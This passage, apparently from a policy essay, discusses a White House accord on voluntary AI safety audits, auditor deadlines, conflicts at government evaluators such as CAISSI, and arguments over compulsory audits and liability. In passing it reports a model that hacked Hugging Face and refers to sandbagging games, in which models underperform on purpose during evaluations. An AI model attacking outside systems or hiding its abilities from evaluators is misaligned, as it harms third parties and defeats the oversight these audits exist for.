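The committee resembles the one that American law requires for financial audits, and should make it harder for managers to hide a bad report. An internal team alone might not be enough. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the outside auditor's report also stays within the company unless the board decides otherwise, because publication is not one of the four commitments.

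The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the following ones (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

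Oddly, the company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for writing the standards that the auditor will apply. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. Their engineers know the systems best, so their help is valuable, but a standard written only by the audited companies is likely to require what they already do.

No American law will require any of these companies to let an outsider check its safety claims until Illinois's first audits in 2028. The accord's audits are therefore the main test in 2027 of whether voluntary audits work. Each company could let readers judge its audit by publishing, in January, the auditor's name, the auditor's fee and any other business with the company, the access granted, the completion date, and whether the auditor may publish without the company's approval.

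### Government testers have conflicts too

A publicly funded evaluator doesn't depend on the company's fees, but it can still depend on politicians. The UK and US governments already run such bodies. The US one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department that works on AI safety. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). An administration that wants American companies to win the AI race has its own reasons to prefer favorable evaluations.

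In August, the White House decided not to publish the framework it would use to vet frontier models before release, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release it and argued that Congress needed full access while considering its own rules. There is a case for hiding individual test questions, for the same reason that the questions about biological weapons stay secret, but not for hiding the criteria for passing. Without those criteria, nobody outside can tell what a government approval means.

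### The argument over compulsory audits

The companies that signed the accord present it as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it wasn't the only thing they would ever do, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious and said ways to address the "very real risks" were still under discussion. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

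Trump opposes new federal legislation and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said the models are so complex that it is hard for anyone to come in and examine them, which is a reason to doubt outside audits in general. The sandbagging games showed that this difficulty is real, but it is a weaker argument against audits of a company's conduct, which depend more on records and interviews than on understanding the weights. For example, METR's reviewers improved Anthropic's own account of its training even though interpretability remains unsolved.

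Sceptics have a better argument when they point to the lack of standards and qualified auditors. A legal duty creates demand for audits on a fixed date, whether or not anyone can do them well, and companies will hire whoever is available. Auditors may then concentrate on whatever is easiest to document, and developers may concentrate on satisfying the auditors. Illinois's delay until 2028 reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

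The audit fee is less of an obstacle. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and the largest developers earn many times more than that. Losing secrets and engineers' time could cost a developer more than the fee.

Critics of the accord want legal consequences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves". Companies also made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and kept them unevenly. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

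Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so in principle the company would want an honest auditor and would buy any checks worth their cost. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it is worth. It also depends on courts that have yet to decide how existing law applies. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Such lawsuits can force a developer to hand over internal records that no auditor has seen, but only after someone has been harmed and sued.
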